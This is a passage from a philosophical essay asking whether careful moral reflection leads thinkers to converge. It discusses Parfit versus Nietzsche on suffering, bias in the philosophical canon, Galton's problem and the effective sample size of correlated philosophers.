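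Kant and Bentham wrote about the same acts little more than a decade apart. Both thought hard about them, and no fact that either lacked would obviously have settled their dispute. Bentham held that an act that harms nobody cannot be a crime, while Kant thought that people have duties to themselves and that nature's purposes help determine those duties. Many present-day Kantians accept duties to oneself without appealing to nature's purposes, so Kant's main principle may not have required his conclusion. But this does not show that Kant would have abandoned that appeal with more thought.

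In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may interfere with adults only to prevent harm to others, but he excluded "backward states of society", where he thought despotism was legitimate if it aimed at improvement and achieved it. He reasoned that liberty benefits only people who can improve through free discussion. Mill had worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed much of India, so he had a personal interest in this exception. He also overlooked an argument he would soon make about women, that nobody can discover what they are capable of while men control them. It should be equally hard to discover what Indians are capable of while a British company controls them.

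It is fairer to call these conclusions failures of reflection only when we can explain the mistake in terms the philosopher already accepted. By this test, Mill's views on empire and Kant's on race are clear failures, and Aristotle's are partly so. Kant's views on sex may not be, since an objector would have to persuade him to give up a premise he held. Without the test, it is tempting to call all of them failures, because that preserves the idea that good reflection leads to our own views.

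### Parfit's Convergence Claim and the case of Nietzsche

Derek Parfit made the most explicit attempt to test convergence against a past philosopher. In *On What Matters* (2011), he defended what he called the Convergence Claim, that people would have similar normative beliefs (beliefs about what people have reason to do or want) if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same normative concepts, understood and carefully reflected on the relevant arguments, and were free from distorting influences. In some versions, he said that "nearly all" people would. The usual account of ideal conditions does not require people to use the same concepts, but Parfit relied heavily on this requirement.

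Parfit was a moral realist who thought that people recognise some normative truths by intuition. He thought he would have no good reason to trust his own intuitions if well-informed, unbiased people had conflicting ones. Janaway (2016) explains in *Attitudes to suffering* that this is why Parfit devoted a long chapter to Friedrich Nietzsche, the nineteenth-century German critic of Christian morality. Parfit considered Nietzsche the most influential and admired moral philosopher of the last two centuries, and Nietzsche seemed to reject one of the beliefs that Parfit thought most secure.

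Parfit believed that all suffering is bad in itself, both because it is bad for the person who suffers and because it makes the world worse. By "in itself" he meant that what suffering is like gives us a reason not to want it, whatever it leads to. He knew that people who think criminals deserve to suffer would deny that all suffering makes the world worse. But he thought that even they must accept that it is bad for the criminal, since otherwise it would not be a punishment. Nietzsche, however, mocked the wish to abolish suffering and wrote in *Beyond Good and Evil* that the discipline of suffering had produced every enhancement of humanity so far.

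Some of Parfit's reasons for thinking that Nietzsche did not really disagree were about Nietzsche's state of mind. Parfit suggested that Nietzsche's mind was beginning to disintegrate in his last works, and that he tried to believe everything was good because he needed to come to terms with his own suffering. If so, Nietzsche was under a distorting influence, and his dissent would not count against the Convergence Claim. Janaway replies that the relevant passages come largely from *The Gay Science* and *Beyond Good and Evil*, which Nietzsche wrote when he was perfectly sane. Affirming life as a whole also does not require believing that every part of it is good. A person can love a city and want it to stay just as it is without thinking everything about it is good.

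Parfit also argued that Nietzsche contradicted himself, and that when Nietzsche "disagrees with himself, he does not clearly disagree with us". Janaway finds that Nietzsche's views changed over sixteen years of writing, but finds no direct contradictions, and doubts that many authors would be more consistent. Janaway's reply seems right. If we excluded witnesses who changed their minds, we might also have to exclude Kant, who may have had second thoughts about race.

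Parfit argued that Nietzsche understood moral claims as commands, and so seldom used the concept of what someone morally ought to do. Someone who lacks a concept cannot use it to contradict anybody. But Nietzsche could still deny that there was anything people morally ought to do, and Janaway counts this as an important disagreement. Nietzsche also kept the words "good" and "bad" after giving up "good and evil", and he regularly called things harmful or unhealthy, which suggests that he thought people had reasons to avoid them.

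Janaway thinks Nietzsche valued suffering for more than its effects. This would rule out the most promising way to reconcile Nietzsche with Parfit, who could easily accept that suffering can be worthwhile for its effects, since a painful operation can be worth having even though the pain is bad. In *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche complains that compassionate people rush to remove suffering without knowing what it means in the sufferer's life. Suffering can change how people understand themselves, release them from old feelings and give them new abilities. Janaway compares this to the psychologist Kay Redfield Jamison's statement that she would probably choose to have bipolar disorder, because it had made her feel things more deeply. Nobody would miss the pain of an operation if a pill could replace it, but no pill could give someone the experience of having grown through suffering, because the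 suffering is an essential part of that experience.

G. E. Moore, an early twentieth-century British philosopher, argued that a good whole may need a part that is bad in itself. If suffering is such a part, Nietzsche could still agree with Parfit that it is bad in itself. Janaway answers with an argument from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who found it incoherent to say that we have reason to protect a whole because of what a part contributes, but no reason to protect the part. Dancy concluded that a part's value can change from one whole to another. On this view, suffering has no fixed value of its own. It can be worth wanting when someone grows through it, but not when it remains meaningless. Janaway thinks this view fits Nietzsche's writings best, but admits that they do not settle every detail.

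Delon, in *Strangers to ourselves*, defends a similar reading and considers whether Parfit could answer that suffering makes a life story compelling only because it is bad. Delon replies that suffering contributes by giving a person resistance to overcome, and that this does not depend on its being bad. This is plausible for a composer struggling with a difficult piece, but less so for someone under torture, who may have nothing to achieve. Janaway himself observes that Nietzsche need not think the agony of grasping a red-hot iron is crucial to a good life. So Parfit and Nietzsche may differ less about which suffering to relieve than about why it is bad.

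Nietzsche and Parfit's disagreement about equality seems deeper. In *Nietzsche and the hope of normative convergence* (2017), Huddleston argues that Nietzsche's views on equality and suffering are more radical than Parfit allows, and that Nietzsche's scepticism about morality does not depend entirely on the belief that morality needs God. McDonald summarises the argument in a 2018 review of *Does Anything Really Matter?*, the collection that contains the chapter. If Huddleston is right, Parfit could not remove the disagreement just by showing Nietzsche that there can be moral truths without a divine lawgiver. Someone who thinks the flourishing of a few exceptional people matters more than the welfare of everyone else disagrees with most modern ethics about whom to help, whatever he thinks about pain.

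Sepielli, who also reviewed the collection, thinks that Huddleston makes Nietzsche a more formidable opponent than Parfit wanted. He offers Parfit another reply: Nietzsche mainly asked which values are good for people to adopt, not which are correct. But Nietzsche and Parfit would still disagree about what is good for people. In *Nietzsche's Mountain* (2017), Parfit still maintained that Nietzsche, for most of his life, neither believed that suffering was good nor denied that it was bad.

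Whichever reading of Nietzsche is correct, the test has a weakness, because its conditions are so demanding that a determined defender can find a reason to exclude almost anyone who disagrees. Parfit also applied them less strictly to people who agree. If Nietzsche's illness disqualifies him, an atheist might say that believing God forbids slavery disqualifies Gregory too. According to a review of Parfit's third volume in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, winning over particular philosophers matters less if their arguments continue to persuade others. Convergence depends on whether a well-informed person could find Nietzsche's view of suffering convincing after careful thought, and Janaway and Delon suggest that someone could.

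### Does lasting disagreement count against convergence?

Brian Leiter, a philosopher and Nietzsche scholar, draws the opposite lesson from history. His essay in the National Humanities Center's *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (2010) concentrates on Western philosophers, who share many beliefs and have spent their lives thinking about ethics, rather than on disagreements between distant cultures. After two thousand years, these philosophers have not agreed on a single foundational claim. They still dispute whether an action is right because of its consequences or because of the reasons behind it, and whether ethics should be about actions at all or about character. Leiter sees no sign that utilitarians and Kantians are getting closer, though utilitarians may regard Mill as an improvement on Bentham.

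Leiter argues that ignorance, irrationality and bias cannot explain this disagreement. Many past philosophers had private incomes and little to gain from their conclusions, and their successors have worked on the same questions in universities for over a century. He prefers an explanation he finds in Nietzsche, which is that there are no moral facts and philosophers accept premises that suit their psychological needs. Someone can therefore construct an apparently good argument for almost any morality, on this view.

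The disagreement Leiter reports cannot by itself establish that there are no moral facts. One commenter on the essay pointed out that people also believe economic theories that suit them, although there are facts about the economy. Another noted that Leiter's observation would be striking even if there were moral facts, because it would mean that the methods of moral philosophy do not help people agree on them. This second point is the one that bears directly on convergence.

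In a reply to Leiter, Ralph Wedgwood argues that philosophers agree much more about cases than about theories. In his view, they all think that people should normally keep promises, avoid lying, refrain from killing and torture, and help those in need, and they disagree mainly about why. He thinks the cases that divide them are almost all artificial, such as those involving runaway trolleys. Julian Young, in another reply, says that Kantians, utilitarians and Nietzscheans all accept that parents should care for their children. He thinks theorists disagree because they look for principles without exceptions, even though moral truths hold only for the most part.

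This kind of agreement can mislead. Aristotle could have accepted most of Wedgwood's list and still defended slavery, because he disagreed about how the rules applied to people he considered natural slaves. Young's examples of plain moral truths include the claim that gods should be worshipped, which many of his readers would reject. Philosophers today disagree about everyday conduct as well as trolley problems, including whether people may eat meat and how much of their income they should give to the poor.

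Still, agreement about some cases has clearly grown. Hardly any philosopher would now defend slavery, so it is an exception to the worry, described in Sampson's *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, that philosophers are no closer to agreement than they were in Socrates' time. Wedgwood, quoted in BMJ's *Concord in Ethics and Bioethics* (2010), has also suggested that something about philosophy itself has pushed philosophers towards liberal views on homosexuality and the death penalty. Bentham's essay supports this, but Kant's treatment of the same subject does not. A simpler possible explanation, offered in the BMJ post, is that academics have easier access to the relevant scientific evidence. Philosophers' opinions may also have changed because the societies around them did.

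Wedgwood also replies that philosophers who defend rival theories in print may hardly disagree. One may defend a theory while thinking it only 40% likely to be true, with two rivals at 30% each. Another may give nearly the same probabilities but slightly favour one of the rivals. This might describe many people working in ethics today, whose profession rewards original positions, but it fits Kant poorly, since he was not hesitant about sexual morality.

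Philosophers may have kept disagreeing about ethics because its questions are very hard. Wedgwood compares the foundations of ethics to string theory in physics and to a dispute among historians about whether the English Reformation came mainly from the government or from ordinary people. Experts haven't settled either, but that doesn't mean there is no answer. If ethics is this hard, two thousand years of dispute are weaker evidence against eventual convergence than Leiter supposes. But the difficulty is no reason to expect convergence either, so anyone who predicts it needs other evidence.

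Parfit's reply that moral reasoning free of religion is still young rests on a comparison with science. Religion may have held back ethics, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, just as it held back the study of nature before the scientific revolution. This is a reason to discount some old disagreements, but Aristotle's defence of slavery owes little to religion, and non-religious philosophers have continued the dispute between Kantians and utilitarians. The reply also weakens the evidence for convergence that past philosophers can provide. If religious reasoning is too unreliable for its disagreements to count, then Gregory's agreement with modern readers about slavery should not count for much either.

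## How the choice of philosophers favours the present

Most people who thought hard about how to live left nothing to read. The philosophers whose moral views we can look up today are a biased sample of all those thinkers, because a thinker usually needs money, status and other people's approval to reach modern readers, and approval depends partly on what the thinker concluded.

### From a thinker to a reader

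A woman enslaved in a Roman household in Gregory of Nyssa's time might have worked out for herself that nobody can own a human being. She probably couldn't write, and if she could, nobody would have published her. Gregory had an education, a congregation and a Church that preserved his sermons, so we know his views on slavery but not hers, although she had more reason to consider the question. In most premodern societies, the few people who could write were mainly men from prosperous families, priests and officials. We know what people in societies without writing said only if somebody else recorded it, often a missionary or colonial official. Relying on written work therefore excludes many of the people who were most likely to disagree with philosophers about who should obey whom.

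Before printing, a book also needed someone to copy it by hand every few generations to survive. The Cārvāka thinkers of ancient India, who rejected gods and an afterlife, are known mainly from quotations in their opponents' books. Rulers sometimes destroyed books that copyists had preserved. A reader commenting on Daily Nous' *The History of Racism in Philosophy* (2014) cites China's Qing emperors, whose officials persecuted scholars and destroyed or rewrote philosophical texts to protect the dynasty. The churches, courts and universities that decided what to keep also shaped the societies in which many modern readers grew up. The surviving books are therefore more likely to suit those readers than the lost ones would have been, even though copyists and censors could not have favoured authors for agreeing with people in the twenty-first century.

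Translation excludes more thinkers, and it can also leave a thinker known only for passing on someone else's work. Platzky Miller and Cantor (2023), in *The Future of the History of Philosophy*, point out that popular histories of Western philosophy tend to skip the years from about 450 to 1050, when most philosophers who used Greek sources worked in Byzantium and the Islamic world. Ibn Rushd, who lived in Spain and Morocco in the twelfth century, influenced European philosophy for some four hundred years. Yet these histories often mention him only for preserving and transmitting Aristotle's work, so their readers don't learn what he himself thought.

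Teachers then choose among the books that students can read. Guerrero (2022), in *To Be a Department of Philosophy*, describes a cycle of ignorance in which teachers who never learned about a tradition don't teach it, so their students can't teach it either. He reports that in 2016 only 10% of the 118 doctoral programmes in philosophy in the United States and Canada had a specialist in Chinese philosophy on their regular staff, and says that very little had changed six years later. Moral philosophers can't count on other subjects to fill the gap. Alasdair MacIntyre, quoted in *Philosophical Anthropology* in The Philosophers' Magazine, complains that nobody expects graduate students in ethics to have studied anthropology, although nobody would let them work on the philosophy of physics without knowing any physics.

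The results are visible in what philosophers cite. In *The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy*, Schwitzgebel, Huang and colleagues (2017) checked the original language of every work cited by the 93 research articles in the latest issues, as of September 2016, of twelve leading English-language philosophy journals. Of 3,556 citations, only 90 (3%) were to works first written in another language, and 68 of the articles (73%) cited no such work. The only other languages were ancient Greek, Latin, German, French and Italian, so no article cited a work written in Chinese, Sanskrit or Arabic, even in translation.

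Philosophers elsewhere read more widely. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also examined leading Chinese-language journals. In those not devoted to the history of Chinese philosophy, 32% of citations were to works first written in Chinese, 44% to works in English and 24% to works in other languages. In Spanish-language journals, only 20% of citations were to works in Spanish.

The study has limits as evidence about moral thought. The twelve journals cover all of philosophy, specialists in Asian philosophy often publish elsewhere, and an English article about Confucius would count as an English source. Only 63 of the 3,556 citations were to anything published before 1850, so most of what philosophers in these journals know about past philosophers probably comes from their education. That makes the choice of what to teach more important.

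### How Africa and Asia left the history of philosophy

European historians of philosophy did not always begin with the Greeks. Johann Jakob Brucker's *Critical History of Philosophy* (1742) contains hundreds of pages on earlier thinkers and on thinkers outside Europe. Park's *Africa, Asia, and the History of Philosophy* (2013) describes how this changed between 1780 and 1830, when historians influenced by Kant began to present philosophy as steady progress from the Greeks to Kant.

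*Rotten in Kaliningrad* (Giunta, 2014), a review of Park's book, explains that Park holds Christoph Meiners, a professor at Göttingen, more responsible than Kant or Hegel for the exclusion of Africans and Asians from the history of philosophy. Meiners supplied racial arguments for leaving them out, and Kantian historians such as Wilhelm Tennemann used them. Kant told his students that people before the Greeks had thought in images rather than concepts, and that the Egyptians were children compared with the Greeks. Park argues that Hegel wrote Asia and Africa out of philosophy's history partly to defend himself against the theologian August Tholuck, who had accused him of pantheism, the belief that God and the world are the same thing. Tholuck considered Asian philosophy pantheistic too.

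The reader who mentioned the Qing censors offers another explanation, that Europeans may have been responding to worse news from China. Jesuit missionaries around 1600 had reported lively philosophical debate there, while a British envoy who set out in 1792 described a submissive and stagnant country. This might explain some of the change in opinions about China. It does not explain why historians dropped India just as European interest in Sanskrit literature was growing, or why they did so despite the objections of Friedrich Schlegel, who had studied Indian thought and argued that it was real philosophy.

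Whatever their motives, historians who choose philosophers for leading up to Kant will find that philosophy progressed towards Kant. Their list is therefore not evidence that reflection tends to lead towards his views.

### Would a wider canon help?

In *Taking Back Philosophy* (2017), Bryan Van Norden, a specialist in Chinese philosophy, uses Park's history to argue for change. *Racist curricula and the challenge of multicultural philosophy* (Rogacz, 2018) sets out his case. Van Norden found that only six of the top fifty American philosophy departments with doctoral programmes had a regular member who taught Chinese philosophy. He argues that Europeans once recognised Chinese thought as philosophy, so its exclusion was a decision that can be reversed. He also argues that thinkers in different traditions discuss the same unsolved problems and can correct one another. For example, Hobbes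 hoped to keep order through fear and self-interest, but Confucius gave reasons to doubt that these would make people obey the law.

Van Norden blames the gap on structural rather than personal racism, and many of his critics dispute this. Taliaferro, who teaches Islamic philosophy, objects in *Less Manifesto, More Philosophy* (2018) that he never shows that prejudice explains the gap better than a shortage of qualified scholars. Readers of Daily Nous' *A Way Western Philosophy Is Racist* (2017) suggested laziness and inertia. Brian Leiter's blog post *Anglophone departments aren’t “Departments of European and American Philosophy”* (2016) points out that many leading departments also neglect long stretches of European philosophy, including the twelfth to fourteenth centuries. These replies may clear philosophers of racism, but they don't improve the evidence for convergence, because a sample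 without Chinese philosophers is equally unrepresentative whether prejudice or a shortage of teachers kept them out. Leiter's point also suggests that the sample is narrow even for Europe.

Taliaferro also defends teaching Western philosophy first in American universities, because it has done the most to shape the society most of their students will live in. That is a reasonable way to educate citizens, but it is a poor way to choose witnesses because it selects philosophers for their influence on the people who will judge them.

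Tampio goes further in *Not all things wise and good are philosophy*, arguing that philosophy is a particular tradition that began with Plato's *Republic*, and that Confucius and the Muslim theologian al-Ghazali were doing something else, which may be just as worthwhile. On this definition, any agreement among philosophers is agreement within one tradition. But Confucius reflected on morality, so he would still be a relevant witness even if we didn't call him a philosopher.

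Another reader of Daily Nous raised a more serious possible reply, that Western philosophy might dominate because it is better. If teachers had chosen philosophers for the quality of their reasoning, regardless of their conclusions, the choice would not favour modern opinions. But Guerrero observes that defenders of the usual list know little or nothing about what it leaves out, so they can't have made the comparison. According to a review of Van Norden's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, every philosopher who has seriously engaged with other traditions finds much of philosophical value in them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who found Chinese philosophy worthless would be unlikely to spend years learning to read it.

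### Why the past seems to lead to the present

Even readers who had every book ever written would have to choose which authors to admire, and they often admire those who were "ahead of their time". Readers who use that phrase assume that history was heading towards their own opinions. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people today get their values largely from the society around them, so "it's trivial that values have historically trended toward modern values!"

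This would be so even if a society's moral views followed a random walk like the one described earlier, moving one unit each year. The views of 100 years ago would typically be about 10 units from today's, and those of 25 years ago about 5 units. A historian who measured past views by their distance from present ones would see a long approach to the truth, although the views were not heading anywhere. A hundred years from now, the society's views would typically be about 10 units from today's, and a new historian would see an approach to a different truth.

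The society may still have made progress. But its distance from present views would shrink either way, so we can't use the shrinking to determine whether it did. We would need some other test, such as whether people in the past made mistakes by their own standards.

Moral losses are also harder to notice than moral gains. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain that pointing out a moral decline often means defending an opinion that has become unacceptable. Their example is total utilitarianism, the view that adding happy people makes the world better. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people, and a total utilitarian might regard the absence of those extra people as an enormous loss. A nineteenth-century author who called large families a duty to the future gets no praise today for being ahead of the times, even though,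 if total utilitarians are right, that author saw something most people have since forgotten.

### A hundred thinkers and ten questions

Even close agreement between a past thinker and modern readers can be a coincidence when there are many thinkers to choose from. Suppose 100 thinkers each answer ten yes-or-no moral questions by tossing a coin. Of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, one matches today's views on all ten questions and ten match on exactly nine, so each thinker has an 11 in 1,024 chance, or about 1.1%, of matching on at least nine. The chance that none of the 100 does so is (1 − 11/1,024)¹⁰⁰, or about 34%, which leaves about a 66% chance that at least one will seem to have anticipated modern morality. With 500 thinkers, the chance is more than 99%.

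The same calculation works for any other set of answers. If people today held the opposite view on all ten questions, they would have the same 66% chance of finding a prophet among the same 100 thinkers, though the prophet would be a different person. Real readers also set an easier test, because they may praise a thinker for one striking opinion, and about half of the coin-tossers will agree with them on any single question.

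Philosophers don't answer at random, and their answers to different questions are related. The coin-toss example shows only that one impressive match means little if it was found by searching through many people. A fairer test would fix the list of thinkers and the questions beforehand, then count every position each thinker took, including the embarrassing ones. The 100 coin-tossers give 1,000 answers in total, and about 95% of the time between 469 and 531 of these will match today's views. If real thinkers matched on 600, chance would be a poor explanation, at least if they had formed their views independently.

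A researcher could take the list of philosophers from Brucker's history, since Brucker chose them in 1742 without knowing what people would believe now. The list would still leave out everyone whose work had already disappeared or had never reached Europe. Even if the philosophers often agreed with present moral views, that would not show that reflection was the reason, because their neighbours who never studied philosophy might have agreed at least as often. To find out what reflection contributed, the researcher would have to compare the two groups, or compare each philosopher's early opinions with their later ones.

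### Can good reasons answer the objection?

A defender of the philosophers can reply that readers judge arguments as well as conclusions. Suppose a man in 1869 believes that wives should obey their husbands. He reads Mill's *The Subjection of Women*, finds that he can't answer it, and changes his mind. He didn't pick Mill for agreeing with him, so a preference for authors who share his views can't explain why he now thinks Mill was right. If many readers have had this experience, selection doesn't fully explain why people today agree with philosophers like Mill.

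The reply is a good one, and it explains why Mill, who gave reasons for his view, is a better witness than a coin-tosser who happened to favour equality. But we also have to count the readers Mill failed to persuade. Sigmund Freud translated several of Mill's essays as a young man, including one on women's rights, and told his fiancée in 1883 that Mill was wrong about them. Arguments for conclusions that most people now reject have also persuaded readers. In 1550 the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used Aristotle's theory of natural slavery to defend the conquest of the Americas.

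So the defender needs to show that persuasion works better in one direction. If 30 out of 100 opponents of equality change their minds after reading Mill, and 30 out of 100 supporters change theirs after reading an equally able opponent, then arguments change minds without producing agreement. If only five of the supporters change their minds, the arguments do favour equality. Nobody has such figures for the readers of past philosophers. Figures for readers today would be hard to interpret, because people who grew up with women voting and holding office may find Mill easier to believe than his first readers did.

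Persuasion also depends on what a reader already accepts. Mill could rely on readers who already disliked unearned privilege and thought people should rise by their own efforts. His success with them would show that reflection can change the minds of people who start from those views. A reader who thinks a good life consists mainly in performing the role one was born to might understand Mill's whole argument and see no reason to accept its premises.

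## What agreement among related thinkers can show about unrelated ones

Even a fair sample of European philosophers would have a weakness as evidence about everyone else, because many of them learned their ethics from the same few books or from one another. When they agree, we can't count each of them as a separate witness. Anthropologists faced the same problem when they began comparing whole societies.

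### Galton's problem

In 1888 the English anthropologist Edward Tylor told a meeting in London about the customs of some 350 peoples. More than thirty of them named a parent after a child. The Bechuana of southern Africa called the missionary Robert Moffat "father of Mary". In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Tylor reported that 22 of these peoples also had a custom of husbands living with their wives' families, twice as many as he would have expected by chance. He hoped to use such coincidences to find "causes acting over the whole range of mankind".

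The statistician Francis Galton, who was at the meeting, objected that peoples can share customs because they inherited them from common ancestors or borrowed them from neighbours. Such customs are copies of one original, as Bromham, Hua and colleagues explain in *Parasites and politics* (2018). If Tylor's 22 peoples had all descended from four earlier ones, he would have had four coincidences to explain instead of 22. This is now known as Galton's problem. Researchers who ignore it assume, to use Bromham and colleagues' example, that the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than to resemble Zimbabwe.

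The mistake can make a weak theory look strong. Earlier researchers noticed that countries with more parasites tend to have more authoritarian governments, and suggested that the danger of infection makes people conform. But neighbouring countries often have similar climates, and therefore similar parasites, and they often share a political history too, so a few clusters of countries can look like dozens of independent confirmations. When Bromham and colleagues took shared ancestry and location into account, the link was weak or absent.

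*Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) used the distance between capital cities and the family relationships between languages to estimate how much nations resemble one another because of location and shared ancestry. These two factors often explained over half of the variation between nations in wealth, inequality and cultural values. Shared ancestry alone explained about 80% of the variation in one measure of values, which contrasts concern for survival with concern for self-expression.

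They then simulated 236 nations with two traits that had no effect on each other. An ordinary statistical test should find a false link between such traits about 5% of the time. It found one up to 77% of the time when nearby nations strongly resembled one another, and 36% of the time when nations with a common ancestry did. Simply adjusting for each nation's language family reduced the 36% only to 32%, because some nations within a family can be more closely related than others.

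Claessens and colleagues reanalysed 12 published correlations between national traits. After they controlled for location and ancestry, half were compatible with no association, though those six links may still be real. Four of the six correlations from research on values held up, compared with two of the six from research on economic development. The study tested links between traits, not whether people's moral views are converging. But the same problem arises with philosophers, because twenty readers of Aristotle are no more independent of each other than Belgium is of the Netherlands, and their agreement shouldn't be counted as twenty separate confirmations.

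Choosing societies that are far apart helps only partly. Anthropologists compiled a standard sample of 186 cultures for this purpose, yet about half of its variables still show the influence of ancestry or location, according to Bromham and colleagues. Other researchers have grouped countries into regions with a shared history, but this leaves only six to ten data points, according to *Cultural Differences in Strength of Conformity Explained Through Pathogen Stress*. There may be even fewer independent moral traditions with a long written record.

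### One book and its readers

Influences on philosophers are easier to trace than influences on whole societies, because philosophers often name the authors they learned from. Aristotle wrote the *Nicomachean Ethics* in the fourth century BC. Translators in Baghdad translated it into Arabic in the ninth century, and Ibn Rushd, whom Latin readers called Averroes, finished a commentary on it in Spain in 1177. Hermann the German translated the commentary into Latin in 1240. Martínez Lorca (2021) explains that the two leading Christian theologians of the Middle Ages, Albert the Great and Thomas Aquinas, received the commentary favourably, which helped it spread then and again in the Renaissance.

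Aquinas had another route to Aristotle, since Robert Grosseteste translated the *Ethics* directly from Greek in the 1240s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Influence of Arabic and Islamic Philosophy on the Latin West* describes the translations from Arabic and from Greek as parallel movements. But both routes began with the same book, which Aquinas cited constantly in his *Summa Theologiae*, where he called Aristotle simply "the Philosopher". Francisco de Vitoria lectured on the *Summa* at Salamanca from 1526, and the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius drew on Vitoria and Aristotle in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), which philosophers read across Europe.

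Aristotle thought that lending money at interest was unnatural, because people invented money for exchange and not to breed more money. Aquinas quoted him, and generations of theologians repeated the argument. A reader in 1500 could have listed dozens of distinguished thinkers, from several countries and nearly two thousand years, who agreed that charging interest was wrong. Few people today would conclude that reflection leads everyone to condemn it. These thinkers shared an ancient authority and much the same scripture, so their agreement was a poor guide to what people without those sources would think.

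The same caution applies to conclusions that modern readers like. Ibn Rushd, a Muslim judge in medieval Spain, couldn't get hold of Aristotle's *Politics*, so he wrote a commentary on Plato's *Republic* instead. In it he argued that some women could be philosophers and rulers, and that people in his own society didn't know what women could do because they kept them for bearing children and serving their husbands. Mill made a very similar argument in Victorian England, nearly seven hundred years later. But both men had read the *Republic*, Mill as a boy, and Plato argues there that women can help to govern a city, so neither had to reach that conclusion independently. What they added to Plato may still be separate evidence.

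Borrowing can also link traditions that were once far apart. Nakamura Masanao translated Mill's *On Liberty* into Japanese in 1872, and it became very popular. A Japanese liberal of the 1880s who agreed with Mill may have got his views from him, so their agreement can't show that people in Japan would have reached liberalism on their own. It is still some evidence that a person with a very different education could find Mill's reasons convincing. To know how strong that evidence is, we would need to separate the appeal of Mill's arguments from the appeal of a country that had steamships and a powerful navy.

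### Conformity

Two philosophers who have never read the same book may still agree because each shares the views of the people around them. People absorb moral views long before they study ethics, and they have reasons to keep them, since a thinker who rejects them can lose friends, pupils or a job. Conformity also affects what thinkers publish. Bentham did not publish his essay on homosexuality, so a historian who counted only books published in England in the 1780s would overestimate how much the country's philosophers agreed.

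Conformity may also explain part of philosophers' present agreement about slavery, since those born after abolition grew up among people who already condemned it.

Researchers who study expert advice have found similar causes of agreement. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, quote earlier work saying that experts often have the same information, have similar training and methods, see one another's opinions, and discuss them openly. Most of these are things we would want in experts. Philosophers who read their opponents probably reason better than those who don't, but they also become less independent.

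### Twenty philosophers, fewer than two witnesses

Statisticians can express the loss of independence as an effective sample size, the number of independent witnesses that would provide as much information as a larger group of related ones. Suppose each philosopher's considered view is the view that reflection would give people in general, plus an error that comes from upbringing, teachers and temperament. Averaging the views of many philosophers cancels out independent errors, but not the part of the error that philosophers share because they had the same teachers.

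Let each error have variance *v*, a measure of how widely the errors spread, and let any two errors have correlation *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one philosopher's error tells us nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that the errors are identical. The variance of the average of *n* philosophers is then *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. For *m* independent philosophers it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

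*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper limits on the precision of such sources "tend to be remarkably low". If *n* equally precise sources have errors that all correlate with each other at a positive value *r*, together they are only as informative as some smaller number *m* of independent sources, and *m* can never exceed 1/*r*, however large *n* becomes.

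| Correlation between errors | 20 philosophers count as | 200 philosophers count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 | none |
| 0.1 | 6.90 | 9.57 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.99 | 3.29 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.61 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If the views of 20 philosophers have a correlation of 0.6, the group is equivalent to 1.61 independent witnesses. Adding another 180 philosophers with the same correlation raises that number by only 0.05, while adding one fully independent thinker raises it to 2.61. To get this benefit, a reader has to give the independent thinker about 38% of the total weight. If all 21 thinkers get equal weight, the number rises only to 1.77, so adding a token Chinese philosopher to a long European list does little good.

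Nobody has measured the correlation between philosophers' moral errors, so 0.6 is only an illustration, but it is not an extreme figure for experts. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five facts to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors were as closely related as their forecasts, the group was worth 1.59 independent forecasters. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) also finds that adding more professional forecasters to an average brings sharply diminishing gains.

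An independent witness can be useful without being especially good. A thinker from an unconnected tradition whose errors had twice the usual variance would still add half a unit, about 200 times as much as a twenty-first philosopher from the original group. Broomell and Budescu report a similar result from Hogarth, who showed that a group can gain more from an expert who lowers its average correlation than from one with a better individual record. So readers who reject less familiar thinkers for being less rigorous than Kant may discard more information than they keep, even if they are right about the rigour.

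Experts can agree because they are all correct, as when doctors diagnose the same broken leg, so agreement among philosophers doesn't prove that they share a bias. The formula therefore uses the correlation between their errors, *r*, rather than the correlation between their opinions. If philosophers agree mainly because each has separately noticed the same good reasons, *r* may be small and their agreement may be strong evidence. But common teachers would also produce agreement, so agreement alone can't show whether *r* is small. The history of who read whom is more useful, and it shows that European philosophers shared a lot of their reading.

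Effective sample size also depends on the question. In an example from *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were worth about 217 independent observations for the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. Philosophers, too, may be closely related on one question and nearly independent on another. For example, those shaped by centuries of Christian teaching might make similar errors about sex but unrelated ones about how to distribute income.

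Unanimity can be a sign that people copied an opinion rather than reached it themselves. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a model in which the members of a group sometimes all copy a single opinion and otherwise judge separately. Suppose 200 people answer a yes-or-no question and copy 60% of the time, which gives any two of them a correlation of 0.6. Suppose also that each answer, copied or not, has a 60% chance of being right. If all 200 agree, they almost certainly copied, so their answer still has only a 60% chance of being right. If they divide 120 to 80, they can't all have copied, and the majority is almost certainly right. Real philosophers copy some things and work out others, so the contrast won't be so stark. But a conclusion that a few thinkers reached against their teachers' advice can be better evidence than one that everybody in a school accepts.

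### Universal convergence, regional convergence or neither

Effective sample size measures how much evidence a group of thinkers provides about whatever their agreement bears on, but not whether their agreement bears on people outside the group. We can see this by comparing three hypotheses: universal convergence, regional convergence (with a different endpoint for each family of cultures) and no convergence.

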